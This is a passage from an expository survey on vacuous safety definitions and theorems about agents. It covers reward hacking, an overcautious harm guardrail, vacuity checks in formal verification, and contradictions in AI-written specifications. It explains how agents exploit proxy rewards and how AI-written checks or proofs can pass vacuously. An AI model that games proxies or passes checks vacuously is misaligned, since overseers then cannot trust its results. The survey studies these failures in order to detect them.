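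For known games, Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to their agents. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, found that this needed more work. The 2016 paper had neither constructed the class of *policies* that the theorem requires nor proved that its conditions hold. Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy ζ, computable with the oracle, such that for every policy π in the class some constant c > 0 satisfies

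ζ(actions | observations) ≥ c × π(actions | observations)

for every finite history. A player who uses ζ as a model of each opponent will learn to predict any opponent in the class, and a best reply to this model is also in the class. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to repeated games with computable payoffs. Leike and colleagues had also thought that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary. The newer paper extends the construction beyond two actions and to players with different sets of actions. It also provides a class containing Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future choices. The earlier convergence proof for Self-AIXI had assumed that such a class existed.

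All of these players must use the same reflective oracle, because a player using one oracle can mispredict a player using another. For example, the program that copies the oracle's answer always outputs 0 with one oracle and always outputs 1 with another. In a game with several equilibria, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, a shared oracle can settle the choice before play begins. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it "hard to see how" it could be justified for real players. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The existence proof therefore shows that capable players can meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but gives little reason to expect that independently designed AI systems would.

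### A harm bound that needs a grain of truth

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a grain of truth to bound the risk from an AI system's actions. Their oracle, which estimates probabilities and is not a reflective oracle, has a countable list of theories about the world, each giving a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It starts with a prior over the theories and updates it on the data. A guardrail then rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts the probability of harm above a set limit.

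The main bound assumes that the true theory is on the list, with prior probability w > 0, and does not require the observations to be independent. Choose an acceptable probability of failure δ. The proof has four steps:

1. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability starts at 1/w, and new data never increase it on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is therefore at most δ.
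2. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δw.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. The combined posterior is at most 1, so if α < δw, the true theory stays in the set.
4. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least as high as the true one, at every step and for every action.

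Bengio and colleagues' experiment shows that these assumptions can be satisfied. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. A hidden ten-bit string determines each action's average reward, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the run. The agent knows that all 1,024 possible strings are equally likely, so w = 1/1,024. The guaranteed probability of success is 1 − 1,024α, so α must be below about 0.00005 to keep the failure probability within 5%. Once α reaches 1/1,024, the guaranteed probability of success is no longer positive.

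When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as a simpler one that averages the harm probability over all theories. The bound holds as proved, but in this experiment it gives a guarantee only when α is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious.

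Outside such experiments, the true theory may not be on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that checking whether it is would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. It adds that if the true theory is missing, there is no approximate fallback. Bengio and colleagues do mention one for independent observations, where the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, but this doesn't restore the bound on harm.

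Suppose an action causes harm 10% of the time, and the only two theories put the figure at 1% and 40%. The 1% theory is closer to the truth in relative entropy. If the two start out equally probable and 100 of the first 1,000 observations show harm, the odds in favour of the 1% theory exceed 10<sup>35</sup> to 1. A guardrail that drops the 40% theory and limits the risk of harm to 5% will allow the action, although its real risk is twice the limit.

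The critique's claim that the assumption restates the whole safety problem is less convincing, because we can include the truth in a broad list without knowing which entry it is, for example by listing all computable theories. But the true theory's prior then becomes tiny. If a theory whose shortest program has 1,000 bits gets a prior of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, then α must be smaller still, and the guardrail must consider an enormous number of theories. Some of them will probably predict harm from almost anything. The players' problem can also return if the world contains other systems that make the same calculations, because the true theory has to describe them. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution and the need for one completely correct theory among their open problems.

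### Agents that do nothing

A guardrail that rejects every action is perfectly safe as far as the harm bound is concerned. Arbital's *Safe but useless* recommends a rock as the ideal model of an agent with maximal safety and minimal usefulness. A rock tells no lies, seeks no power and never resists shutdown, so a definition made up only of such prohibitions is satisfiable. (Doing nothing is not always safe, since an autopilot that stops flying the plane can kill everyone on board.)

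A rock that meets a definition only because it does nothing of interest is a *trivial witness*. It shows that a theorem about agents of the defined kind isn't vacuous, but the theorem might still apply only to agents that do nothing useful. An author can rule this out by adding a minimum level of performance to the definition and finding a witness that meets the stricter version.

The added performance must also be worth having. Arbital compares a safety measure to wrapping scissors in foam rubber until they can cut only clay. Its AI example is a powerful system that is allowed to tell us only whether a theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. We could trust a positive answer after checking the proof by machine, but nobody knows how to do enough good with such answers.

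### Rewards that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, found a natural safety definition that has only trivial witnesses. Designers often train an agent on a *proxy* reward because they cannot write down exactly what they want, and the agent may then score well on the proxy while doing badly by the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

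J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and no improvement by one measure is ever a loss by the other.

Two types of pair are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. If one reward function gives every policy the same return, nothing improves by that measure. If both rank all policies in the same order, the proxy is as good as the true reward, and the designers have already solved the problem of writing it down. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, these are the *only* unhackable pairs on the set of all stationary policies, meaning policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. (Their abstract mentions only the case where one reward is constant.)

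Their example of a cleaning robot shows why random choices matter. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the pair of rewards is unhackable. Any improvement on the proxy adds at least 1 to the true return, and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true return cannot fall. But suppose the robot can clean the attic with a probability of 0.99 and do nothing else. Switching to this from cleaning only the kitchen raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.99 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.99.

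The general proof uses the same weakness. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so its return varies smoothly with its action probabilities. If a pair of reward functions is unhackable but the two rank policies differently, some two policies must tie under one function and not under the other. Some small change to one of these policies breaks the tie in the opposite order to the other function's ranking, while leaving that ranking unchanged, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable.

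This argument requires only a little freedom to adjust probabilities. Skalse and colleagues therefore get the same result when they consider only good policies, whose return is within any fixed ε > 0 of the highest, or only nearly deterministic policies, which take one action in each state with probability at least 99%.

If the policies are restricted to a finite set, and at least two of them behave differently, then any reward function forms an unhackable pair with some second reward function that is neither constant on the set nor equivalent to the first. This applies to the set of all deterministic stationary policies, which is finite. Skalse and colleagues find the second function by gradually changing the first until two policies that it ranked differently become tied, and stopping before their order reverses.

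The resulting proxy may be only slightly simpler than the true reward. In an environment with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings. For each of these 12, a simplified proxy can tie exactly one pair of policies, and tying any three makes it value all four equally. Many learning algorithms adjust action probabilities gradually during training, so a guarantee about deterministic policies wouldn't cover the intermediate policies.

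Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the first claim better than the second. As they acknowledge, a hackable pair of reward functions need not lead to hacking in practice. The definition counts every reversal equally, including those involving a policy that would score very well on the true reward but that no learner trained on the proxy would find. It is also symmetric, although designers worry much more about policies that score high on the proxy and low on the true reward.

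Later work responds by changing the definition or the set of policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a new definition of reward hacking. It argues that a definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one, and specify how low the true reward must fall for the result to count as hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but applies it to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired proxy. It proves that the repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable on this set. So if the optimal policy scores strictly higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy, it does at least as well on the true reward. This is a useful guarantee about the outcome of training, and nontrivial examples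 satisfy it because it covers only these two policies.

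## Checking for vacuity by machine

People found the contradictions and witnesses described so far by hand, but software can do part of this work. The methods come largely from formal verification, in which engineers use software to prove that a hardware design or program meets its requirements. Some of these proofs succeed for the wrong reason, and engineers have standard ways to catch them.

### Requests that never come

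A *model checker* is a program that takes a description of a system and a requirement, and checks whether every possible run of the system meets the requirement. If a run doesn't, the model checker shows it as a counterexample. If every run does, the engineer usually has nothing to inspect, because most model checkers then give no example, as Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi noted in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999).

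Suppose every request must eventually get a grant. A system that never sends a request meets this requirement, because no request goes without a grant. This is called *antecedent failure*, because the requirement applies only if there is a request, and that "if" part, or *trigger*, never comes true. Beer and colleagues identified the problem and found an efficient way to detect it. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls AI agents, vacuity checks are now a standard step in commercial model checkers.

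The formal definition covers any part of a requirement that makes no difference, not only a trigger. Suppose a system M satisfies a requirement φ, and ψ is a part of φ. Then ψ *does not affect* φ in M if M still satisfies φ whatever formula replaces ψ. M satisfies φ *vacuously* if some part of φ does not affect φ in M.

We can't try every replacement, but if ψ occurs only once in φ, it is enough to try whichever of "true" and "false" makes φ harder to meet. The procedure is then:

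1. Check that M satisfies φ.
2. Replace one part of φ with "true" or "false", whichever makes φ harder to meet.
3. Run the model checker again. If the harder requirement also passes, M satisfies φ vacuously.
4. If it fails, restore φ and try the next part.

In the example, replacing "grant" with "false" gives the harder requirement that no request ever occurs, because any request would have to lead to something impossible. Replacing "request" with "true" gives the requirement that grants keep coming forever.

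| System | Every request gets a grant | No request ever occurs | Grants keep coming forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| never sends requests or grants | passes | passes | fails |
| sends requests, and grants on a timer | passes | fails | passes |
| grants only on request | passes | fails | fails |

The system with no requests and the one with the timer both satisfy the original requirement vacuously. The timer may be a good design, but the requirement doesn't test whether the system responds to requests. For the system that grants only on request, the check on "no request ever occurs" fails and produces a counterexample, a run that contains a request. Since the original requirement passed, a grant follows the request in that run. Kupferman and Vardi call such a run an *interesting witness*. It gives the engineer an example of the system meeting the requirement, which a "pass" alone does not.

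A simpler test uses the model checker only to find out whether the trigger can ever occur. This detects antecedent failure but not the problem with the timer. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the more general search as one for requirements that a system would still meet if they were stronger. They note that such a requirement is often a sign of a problem in the system, its environment or the requirement itself.

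*LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria et al., 2025) restates the true-or-false shortcut for every formula, but the shortcut can fail when a part occurs more than once. Suppose the requirement is "the light is always on, or the light is always not on", and the system keeps the light on at all times. The requirement passes if "the light is on" is replaced with "true" or "false" in both places. It fails if the replacement is a signal that switches back and forth, so this part does affect the requirement. Checking whether a repeated part affects a requirement is co-NP-complete in a common language for requirements, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

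Ankireddy and colleagues use vacuity rules to discard worthless properties that language models write for computer chips. Their comparison lists eleven earlier tools of this kind, none with a vacuity check.

### Testing the hypotheses of a theorem

Checking a theorem about every agent of some kind by machine usually requires a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that verifies each step of a proof. The program confirms that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, but not that anything satisfies them.

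Consider an agent that sees a red or a green light and then either presses a button or waits. A theorem has three hypotheses:

- H1: The agent presses for at least one color.
- H2: The agent does the same thing for both colors.
- H3: The agent waits for red.

The conclusion is that the agent waits for green, which follows from H2 and H3. But H1 and H3 imply that it presses for green. The four possible policies show what is wrong:

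| For red | For green | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | press | met | met | not met |
| press | wait | met | not met | not met |
| wait | press | met | not met | met |
| wait | wait | not met | met | met |

For any two of the three hypotheses, some policy satisfies both, but no policy satisfies all three. When there are too many policies to list, two tests can replace the table.

One way to check for vacuity is to keep the hypotheses, replace the conclusion with "false", and try to prove the result. Here, the agent waits for red (by H3), so it also waits for green (by H2), which contradicts H1. This proves that no agent meets the hypotheses, so the theorem is vacuous.

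One check for vacuity is to try to prove that some agent, called a witness, meets H1, H2 and H3. Here no agent does. If we drop H2, the agent that presses only for green is a witness, but it is also a counterexample to the theorem's conclusion. If we drop H1, the conclusion still holds, but the only witness is the agent that always waits.

A proved witness shows that the theorem is not vacuous, though the witness may be trivial. If neither test succeeds, the question remains open, because the search for a contradiction may have stopped too early or lacked a necessary lemma. The instructions for *Maestro* (2026), a system in which AI agents develop formal proofs, include a similar warning about refutations: "Lack of a certificate is not evidence of falsity." To overturn a statement, the system needs a proof of its exact negation or a machine-checked model in which the statement is false.

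If both tests succeeded, the axioms behind them would be inconsistent. Anything follows from inconsistent axioms, including the existence of a witness, just as an agent that reasons from them can prove every action safe. *Maestro* therefore tells its judge to note any proof that depends on inconsistent axioms. Anyone relying on a machine-checked witness should likewise check which axioms its proof uses.

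If there is a contradiction, the next step is to find which hypotheses cause it. An *unsatisfiable core* is a set of hypotheses that contradict one another, and it is *minimal* if removing any one of them ends the contradiction. We can find a minimal core by removing hypotheses one at a time, testing after each removal, and putting a hypothesis back only if the contradiction disappears without it. Suppose the theorem also had a hypothesis H4, that the agent runs on a battery. The procedure would discard H4 and keep the other three. The three conditions in Audere's shutdown problem form a minimal core. A core shows which conditions we might drop, but not which of them would be best to drop.

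### Contradictory theorems written by machines

These tests have become more important because language models now translate large numbers of mathematical problems into formal statements, often with mistakes. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) reports that at least 20% of its machine-written statements were incorrect after quality filtering. The system searched for a proof of each statement and of its negation to avoid wasting computation on unprovable statements.

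Searching for a proof of a statement's negation can filter out false statements, but not vacuous ones. A vacuous statement is true, so its negation has no proof, and the statement could pass as a success if this search is the only check.

An example in *Ax-Prover* (2025) shows how easy it is to confuse a false statement with a vacuous one. A badly translated problem requires four different primes chosen from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and concludes that they add up to 190. The paper calls the premises contradictory, but 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy them and add up to 17. The statement is therefore false, not vacuous, and the system exposed the error by proving the statement's negation.

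*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a vacuous statement in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of problems for testing theorem provers. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word made of the letters a and b, whose shortest period is longer than 2<sup>n</sup>. The formal version defined "shortest" incorrectly because it didn't exclude a period of 0. Every word matches itself when shifted by 0 places, so the hypotheses contradicted one another. A language model derived "false" from them and used it to prove the goal, and Lean correctly accepted the proof.

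Requiring a witness would have revealed this mistake. For n = 1, the word that repeats aab forever in both directions has a shortest period of 3, so it meets the intended hypotheses. Anyone who tried to prove that it also met the formal version would have found that 0 counts as a period there.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses a check that resembles the replacement test in model checking. Once a proof is finished, the check replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque placeholder and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. The system then withdraws the theorem's "verified" status.

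The case that led to this check involved a formula for the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. A language model had translated the formal statement back into English, and the translation was judged faithful to the original. A later review of the proof found a problem that comparing the wording had not exposed: two hypotheses, about the completeness and the order of the zeros, contradicted each other.

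*Beyond LLM Judge* warns that none of its checks is perfect, and the theorem about the red and green lights shows one way this check can fail. A proof that uses only H2 and H3 doesn't rely on the conflict with H1, so it stops working when the conclusion changes, and the check misses the conflict. Trying separately to derive "false" from all three hypotheses would reveal it.

Other programs search for witnesses. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a tool that suggests statements from which a target theorem would follow. Since every theorem follows from "false", the tool has to exclude suggestions equivalent to "false". It runs Quickcheck first and then, if necessary, the slower Nitpick. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that Quickcheck tests random cases, while Nitpick searches small finite structures for counterexamples.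 Both can also test the hypotheses of a theorem, because a counterexample to "H1, H2 and H3 together imply false" is an object that meets all three.

### Conflicting instructions for programs and agents

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) presents the Formal Context Protocol, which checks a written request for contradictions before anyone tries to fulfill it. Two language models independently translate the requirements into formal properties, which standard solvers then analyze. The protocol defines a conflict as a sequence of inputs for which no sequence of outputs meets every requirement. When it finds one, it reports the inputs and a minimal core.

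One request was for an email with a greeting, three sentences about features, one sentence about each feature's benefit, and a body of fewer than 7 sentences. Read literally, these instructions require a body of at least 7 sentences, so no email can satisfy them. The solver proved this in 12 seconds and identified six of the ten instructions as a minimal unsatisfiable core. A language model judge had given three emails full marks because it did not count the greeting.

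Another test concerned an AI assistant that handles returns for an online store under eleven rules. If a customer presses "Talk to a human" in the first turn, one rule requires the assistant to hand the customer over at once, and another requires it to ask whether there is anything else. No assistant can obey both rules. The solver found this case in 0.18 seconds. As with Audere's courier, the contradiction arises only if the environment class includes such a situation.

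The protocol also shows that failing to find a contradiction does not prove there is none. The rules for an online checkout made shipping free from $50 and also required that adding items never lower the total charge. These rules conflict because a $49.99 order costs $54.98 with shipping, but a $50 order costs $50. The protocol's search through situations in which individual rules apply missed this conflict because none of those situations lay exactly at the threshold. Searching values near each number in the rules found it in 17 to 65 seconds. In nine other programming tasks, the search through rule situations missed the planted conflict every time under the intended reading of the request, although the protocol's other searches found it.

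Checks for antecedent failure helped with hardware properties written by a language model. The model had treated a rule that users must not add data to a full memory queue as an assumption that they never do. Under that assumption, a requirement about adding data to a full queue covers no cases. The protocol proved that two of the model's properties were vacuous.

Shashank compares the protocol with trusting checks written by AI. On four hardware designs and faulty versions of them, the AI-written properties passed 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23%, and the protocol passed none. In ten programming tasks, the models' own tests passed all 33 violations, and the protocol passed three. The comparison doesn't measure the value of vacuity checks alone, because the protocol also compares the two formal readings of each request. Even on the correct hardware designs, the protocol accepted at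 most 31 of 104 formal readings without human review.

### Checks that never ran

Ordinary software tests can also pass vacuously. In *Silent Success*, Jeon (2026) studied an automated gate that controlled whether a new version of a program could go ahead. One section had two checks for false alarms, and both stopped with an error because nobody had set up a database they needed. The gate counted failures only among checks that had produced a result. Neither had, so the count was zero and the section passed. Another section had run only six of its eight checks. The gate let new versions through in this state for about two weeks.

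"Every check that produced a result passed" is true when no check produced a result, just as every agent that meets an unsatisfiable definition is safe. Jeon's repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate also compared the number of completed checks with the number it should have run, and it immediately rejected the same six-out-of-eight result it had been passing. Jeon recommends testing any such gate on an input where every case fails to run, since an input where everything works can't reveal this fault.

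Jeon found eight more cases of weak evidence accepted as strong, but didn't count the systems without this problem, so the study can't show how common it is.

Some verification tools already have a separate verdict for vacuous results. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning*, describe a tool that reports "vacuous satisfaction" alongside satisfaction and violation. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models write specifications, uses vacuity to distinguish meaningful passes from trivial ones. But *Bounded Loops* finds no automatic equivalent for the commands and test suites that usually check the work of AI agents.

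Quick structural checks are a poor substitute. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes one that tests whether the guarantee a language model attaches to its code refers to a named property. This check can reject a meaningful guarantee that is written out in full and accept one that names a property true of every program.

### Enforcing a contradiction and assuming one

The harm an unsatisfiable definition does depends on how we use it. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) distinguishes rules that a system enforces from assumptions that it relies on. Enforcing "false" is safe because it rejects everything. For example, a regulator that approved only agents meeting an unsatisfiable safety definition would approve no dangerous agents, but no useful ones either. Assuming "false", however, makes every statement provable.

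In Acar and Goldweber's method, a language model writes several formal versions of a rule. A solver orders them by strength, and the model answers narrow questions about how each version differs from the next. The aim is to select the weakest versions that still guarantee the intended rule.

A version that contradicts the known facts can't hold, so it implies the rule vacuously. In one example, the rule is that every request to a payment service must be authenticated, and one version requires every request to come from an approved network address. The service is open to the public and some requests come from other addresses, so this version contradicts the facts.

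Acar and Goldweber prove that a contradictory version does no harm when the method offers it as one of several alternatives. If c can't hold, "c or d" amounts to d. If every alternative is contradictory, the method should report that it has found no suitable version. A solver can check for this when the facts are in formal language, but their implementation omits this check.

In 20 cases that experts reviewed, the method always chose a version that was safe to enforce, while majority vote chose an unsafe one in 25% of cases. On 152 further rules, people inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged and found three unsafe ones, so there may be more. The same model wrote the versions, answered the questions and flagged the suspicious choices, and could have misread a rule the same way each time. These figures don't measure how often a chosen version was satisfiable, since a contradictory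 one counts as safe to enforce.

### What no program can settle

For the red and green lights, a program can try all four policies, but no such method works in general. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of hypotheses in first-order logic, whether anything satisfies them. First-order logic is the standard language of "for all" and "there exists". A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, and another search will eventually find a finite witness if one exists. When the only witnesses are infinite, both searches can run forever.

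A program that searches for a witness by trying one outcome, then two, then three can miss one even when the conditions on preferences are simple. Suppose that for every outcome there is another that the agent prefers, that its preferences are transitive, and that it never prefers an outcome to itself. An agent that can receive any whole number of coins and always prefers more meets these conditions, and a person can think of this example immediately. The program will never find a witness, because with finitely many outcomes there would be at least one to which the agent preferred no other, which violates the first condition.

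In the richer logic of proof assistants, hypotheses can be impossible to satisfy even though no proof of a contradiction exists. Let P be a program that searches for a contradiction in the proof assistant's own axioms and stops if it finds one. Define an ideal agent as one that outputs the number of steps P takes to stop. If the axioms are consistent, P never stops, so no agent meets the definition. But deriving a contradiction from the definition would prove that P never stops, and so that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the proof assistant can't prove its own axioms consistent, so even an unlimited search would find no contradiction in the definition.

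A witness shows that the formal definition is satisfiable, but not that it matches what its author meant. A mistranslation introduced a contradiction in CombiBench, whereas a mistranslation of one of Shashank's tasks removed a contradiction. The task's rules for a gift card capped its balance at $500, added a $5 bonus to any load of $100 or more, and rejected any load that would exceed the cap. Read literally, as intended, the rules require an empty card to accept a load of $495.01, but the bonus then raises the balance to $500.01, which is over the cap. Both translating models counted the bonus as part of the load, which made the rules consistent. The three models that wrote programs for the task did the same, and the protocol certified three violations of the intended rules. Proofs covering every possible input repeated the error because they used the same translation.

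Shashank then added another translator, told to choose the reading that the others had not. This removed the three false approvals, though Shashank designed the step after seeing them. Where two translations disagree, the protocol shows the request's author a specific case that one allows and the other forbids. The author can then decide, without reading either formula, whether the card should accept $495.01.

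## What an argument about an impossible agent still establishes

If no agent meets a definition, every theorem about all agents that meet it is vacuous. The proofs may still be worth keeping, because many use only some of the definition's conditions.

### Tracing the conditions

We can find out what a proof still establishes by noting which conditions each step uses. If the proof uses only conditions A and B, its conclusion holds for every agent that meets them, whether or not that agent meets the rest of the definition. If we can also find an agent that meets both, the result is not vacuous.

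Audere's three conditions for the shutdown problem are weak indifference, sane pure bets and noncircular preferences. Suppose a researcher has proved from them that the agent prefers leaving the button alone to blocking it when blocking lowers utility by one unit, whether or not the button is pressed. No agent meets all three conditions, but the proof uses only weak indifference. Armstrong's agent with utility indifference meets that condition and still pursues its task, so the theorem applies to at least one nontrivial agent.

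A conclusion that needs the clashing conditions together does not survive. In the AI version of Audere's courier story, an agent that takes action NS alarms its evaluators but does cautious work, and one that takes SN keeps them calm and builds factories. If preferences are also transitive, two derivations are possible:

- The agent prefers NS to NN (by sane pure bets) and NN to SN (by weak indifference), so it prefers NS to SN.
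- The agent prefers SN to SS (by sane pure bets) and SS to NS (by weak indifference), so it prefers SN to NS.

A paper with only the first derivation would seem to have discovered that such agents would rather alarm their evaluators.

A proof might use a condition that its conclusion doesn't need, since another proof might do without it. To check, we can drop each condition in turn and look for an agent that meets the other two but violates the conclusion. An agent that ranks actions by expected utility is indifferent between NS and SN, and so is one that averages the two payoffs. A third agent has only the four preferences that Audere's conditions force, which form a circle but include none between NS and SN. These agents cover all three cases, so the conclusion depends on all three conditions.

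A proof can rely on conditions that are never stated. For example, the phrase "the action the agent most prefers" assumes that such an action exists, which rules out circular preferences among the available actions. If the proof is written in a proof assistant, we can delete a hypothesis and check whether the proof still compiles.

### Steps in a proof of impossibility

Together, the two opposite preferences between NS and SN prove that no agent meets the conditions, though they don't help us predict how any agent will behave. This argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*: we assume that something exists, reason about it until we reach a contradiction, and conclude that it is impossible.

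Timothy Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* discusses a variation on Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose p is the largest prime, and let p! be the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p. Dividing p! + 1 by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. Since by assumption there are no other primes, p! + 1 has no smaller prime factor, so it is prime. But it is also larger than p, the largest prime, so it must be composite. This contradiction shows that the assumption is false.

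A reader who takes one of these steps out of the proof can be badly misled. In the proof, we derive that p! + 1 is prime, but for p = 5 the number is 121, which is 11 × 11. We can reuse only the part that doesn't depend on the assumption. For any prime p, dividing p! + 1 by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, so all prime factors of p! + 1 are larger than p. There is therefore always another prime above p and no higher than p! + 1.

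We can treat impossibility proofs about agents the same way. One step in Lattimore and Hutter's proof by contradiction is that a strongly optimal deterministic policy eventually stops playing down three times in a row, but no such policy exists. Their argument also shows that every deterministic policy keeps falling short in some environment, whether or not it ever stops doing this.

### Adding an oracle

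Some agents are impossible only because no program can do what their definition requires. Informal claims about them often begin "if the agent could solve the halting problem, …". In 1939, Alan Turing introduced a way to make such claims exact. He imagined a program with an oracle, a device that correctly answers every yes-or-no question about one fixed problem. "If we could solve B, we could solve A" then becomes "some program with an oracle for B solves A", and mathematicians say that A is *reducible* to B. Nothing in the new statement is impossible, because the oracle is an infinite table of answers, which exists mathematically even if no program could produce it.

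*Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny, 2018) compares two claims about the *validity problem*, which is to decide whether a sentence of first-order logic is true under every interpretation. No program can solve this problem.

- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.
- If the validity problem were decidable, it would also be decidable which sentences of arithmetic are true.

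The first claim is true on the oracle reading. For any program, we can write a sentence which means that a machine following the program's rules eventually stops. The sentence is valid exactly when the program stops, so one question to the oracle is enough to decide whether it stops. The second claim is false because programs with the oracle have their own halting problem, which none of them can solve, and every instance of it can be written as a sentence of arithmetic.

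A program with a validity oracle could test whether any given first-order definition is unsatisfiable with one query, because a definition is unsatisfiable exactly when the statement that nothing meets it is valid. But the program could not determine, for every definition in the language of arithmetic, whether any whole number meets it.

An oracle can also provide a witness where there was none. In the theory of prediction, no computable predictor meets condition D, that on every computable sequence of bits the probability it gives to the next bit approaches 1. With an oracle for the halting problem, a predictor can meet D as follows:

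1. Number all programs 1, 2, 3, ….
2. After seeing t bits, look for the first program that stops on each of the inputs 1 to t + 1, gives the bits seen so far as its first t outputs, and gives 0 or 1 as its next output. The oracle can tell whether a program stops, so the search never gets stuck.
3. Give that next output a probability of 1 − 1/(t + 2).

Whenever the chosen program's next output is wrong, the predictor permanently rules out that program. If program k is the first that generates the whole sequence, the chosen program's output is wrong at most k − 1 times, and after that the probability the predictor gives to the correct bit approaches 1. The theorem that every predictor meeting D learns to predict the digits of π is therefore not vacuous for predictors with this oracle, although it is for ordinary programs.

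The predictor succeeds because it has the oracle and its environment doesn't. An exact claim about an uncomputable agent must therefore specify what both the agent and its environment can compute.

"Unlimited computing power" is too vague for this purpose. Jenny considers an imaginary computer that takes one minute for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before. It completes infinitely many steps in two minutes, so it could solve any problem whose "yes" cases an ordinary program can list one by one. For some pairs of undecidable problems of this kind, an oracle for either one would not let a program solve the other. But if physics allowed a machine that solved one of them in Jenny's way, it would presumably allow a machine that solved the other. A claim about what an agent could do with unlimited power may therefore be true of the accelerating computer and false of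 a program with an oracle.

### What would the impossible agent do?

If a definition contradicts itself, adding an oracle doesn't help, because no policy can meet the definition. People may still want to say "if there were such an agent, it would shut down on request". This is a *counterfactual conditional*, a claim about what would be true if something else were true. Philosophers call a counterfactual a *counterpossible* when its "if" part is impossible.

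On the standard theory of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its first part holds. The first part of a counterpossible holds in no possible world, so the counterpossible is automatically true. *Vacuists* accept this result for all counterpossibles, and Williamson is their leading defender. *Nonvacuists* hold that some counterpossibles are false.

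Lewis's argument for contradictory antecedents, which Williamson spells out, has three premises:

- If A were so, A would be so.
- A contradiction logically implies every statement.
- Whatever follows logically from what would be so would also be so.

If A is a contradiction, the premises imply that if A were true, any statement would be true. Williamson uses another principle to extend this conclusion to impossibilities that aren't logical contradictions: if A could not be true without B, then if A were true, B would be true.

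Nonvacuists start from examples. One from Daniel Nolan concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had constructed a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass, which is impossible. Most people would say that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. Vacuists must accept that, but they must also count it as true that the children would have cared. Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997) argues that it is useful to reason about what we take to be impossible, and uses counterpossibles to analyse such reasoning. His theory adds *impossible worlds*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes as ways things could not have been.

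*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) develops a theory of this kind and gives up Lewis's third premise. In the theory's impossible worlds, any set of statements can be true without its logical consequences being true. Counterfactuals with possible antecedents keep their usual logic, because the theory uses impossible worlds only when the antecedent is true in no possible world.

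Williamson replies that our judgments about such examples come from a useful but fallible habit. We imagine that the first part of a conditional is true and judge whether the second part would then be true. Once we accept the conditional, we reject the one with the opposite second part. The habit works well when the first part is possible, so we don't notice when the first part is impossible. Berto and colleagues object that people don't always reject the opposite conditional. For example, if it were raining and not raining, it seems true both that it would be raining and that it would not be.

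Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, raises a further difficulty for Williamson, who also wants to explain our knowledge of necessity through counterfactuals. On one version of his account, a statement is necessary if it would be true whatever else were true, even its own negation. But someone who accepts a conditional and always rejects the one with the opposite consequent will accept "if A were false, A would be false" and so reject "if A were false, A would be true". They would then judge that nothing is necessary. To solve this, Torza proposes that people avoid contradictions only when their supposition is itself consistent. This would make the habit more reliable than Williamson thinks, and it is compatible with vacuism.

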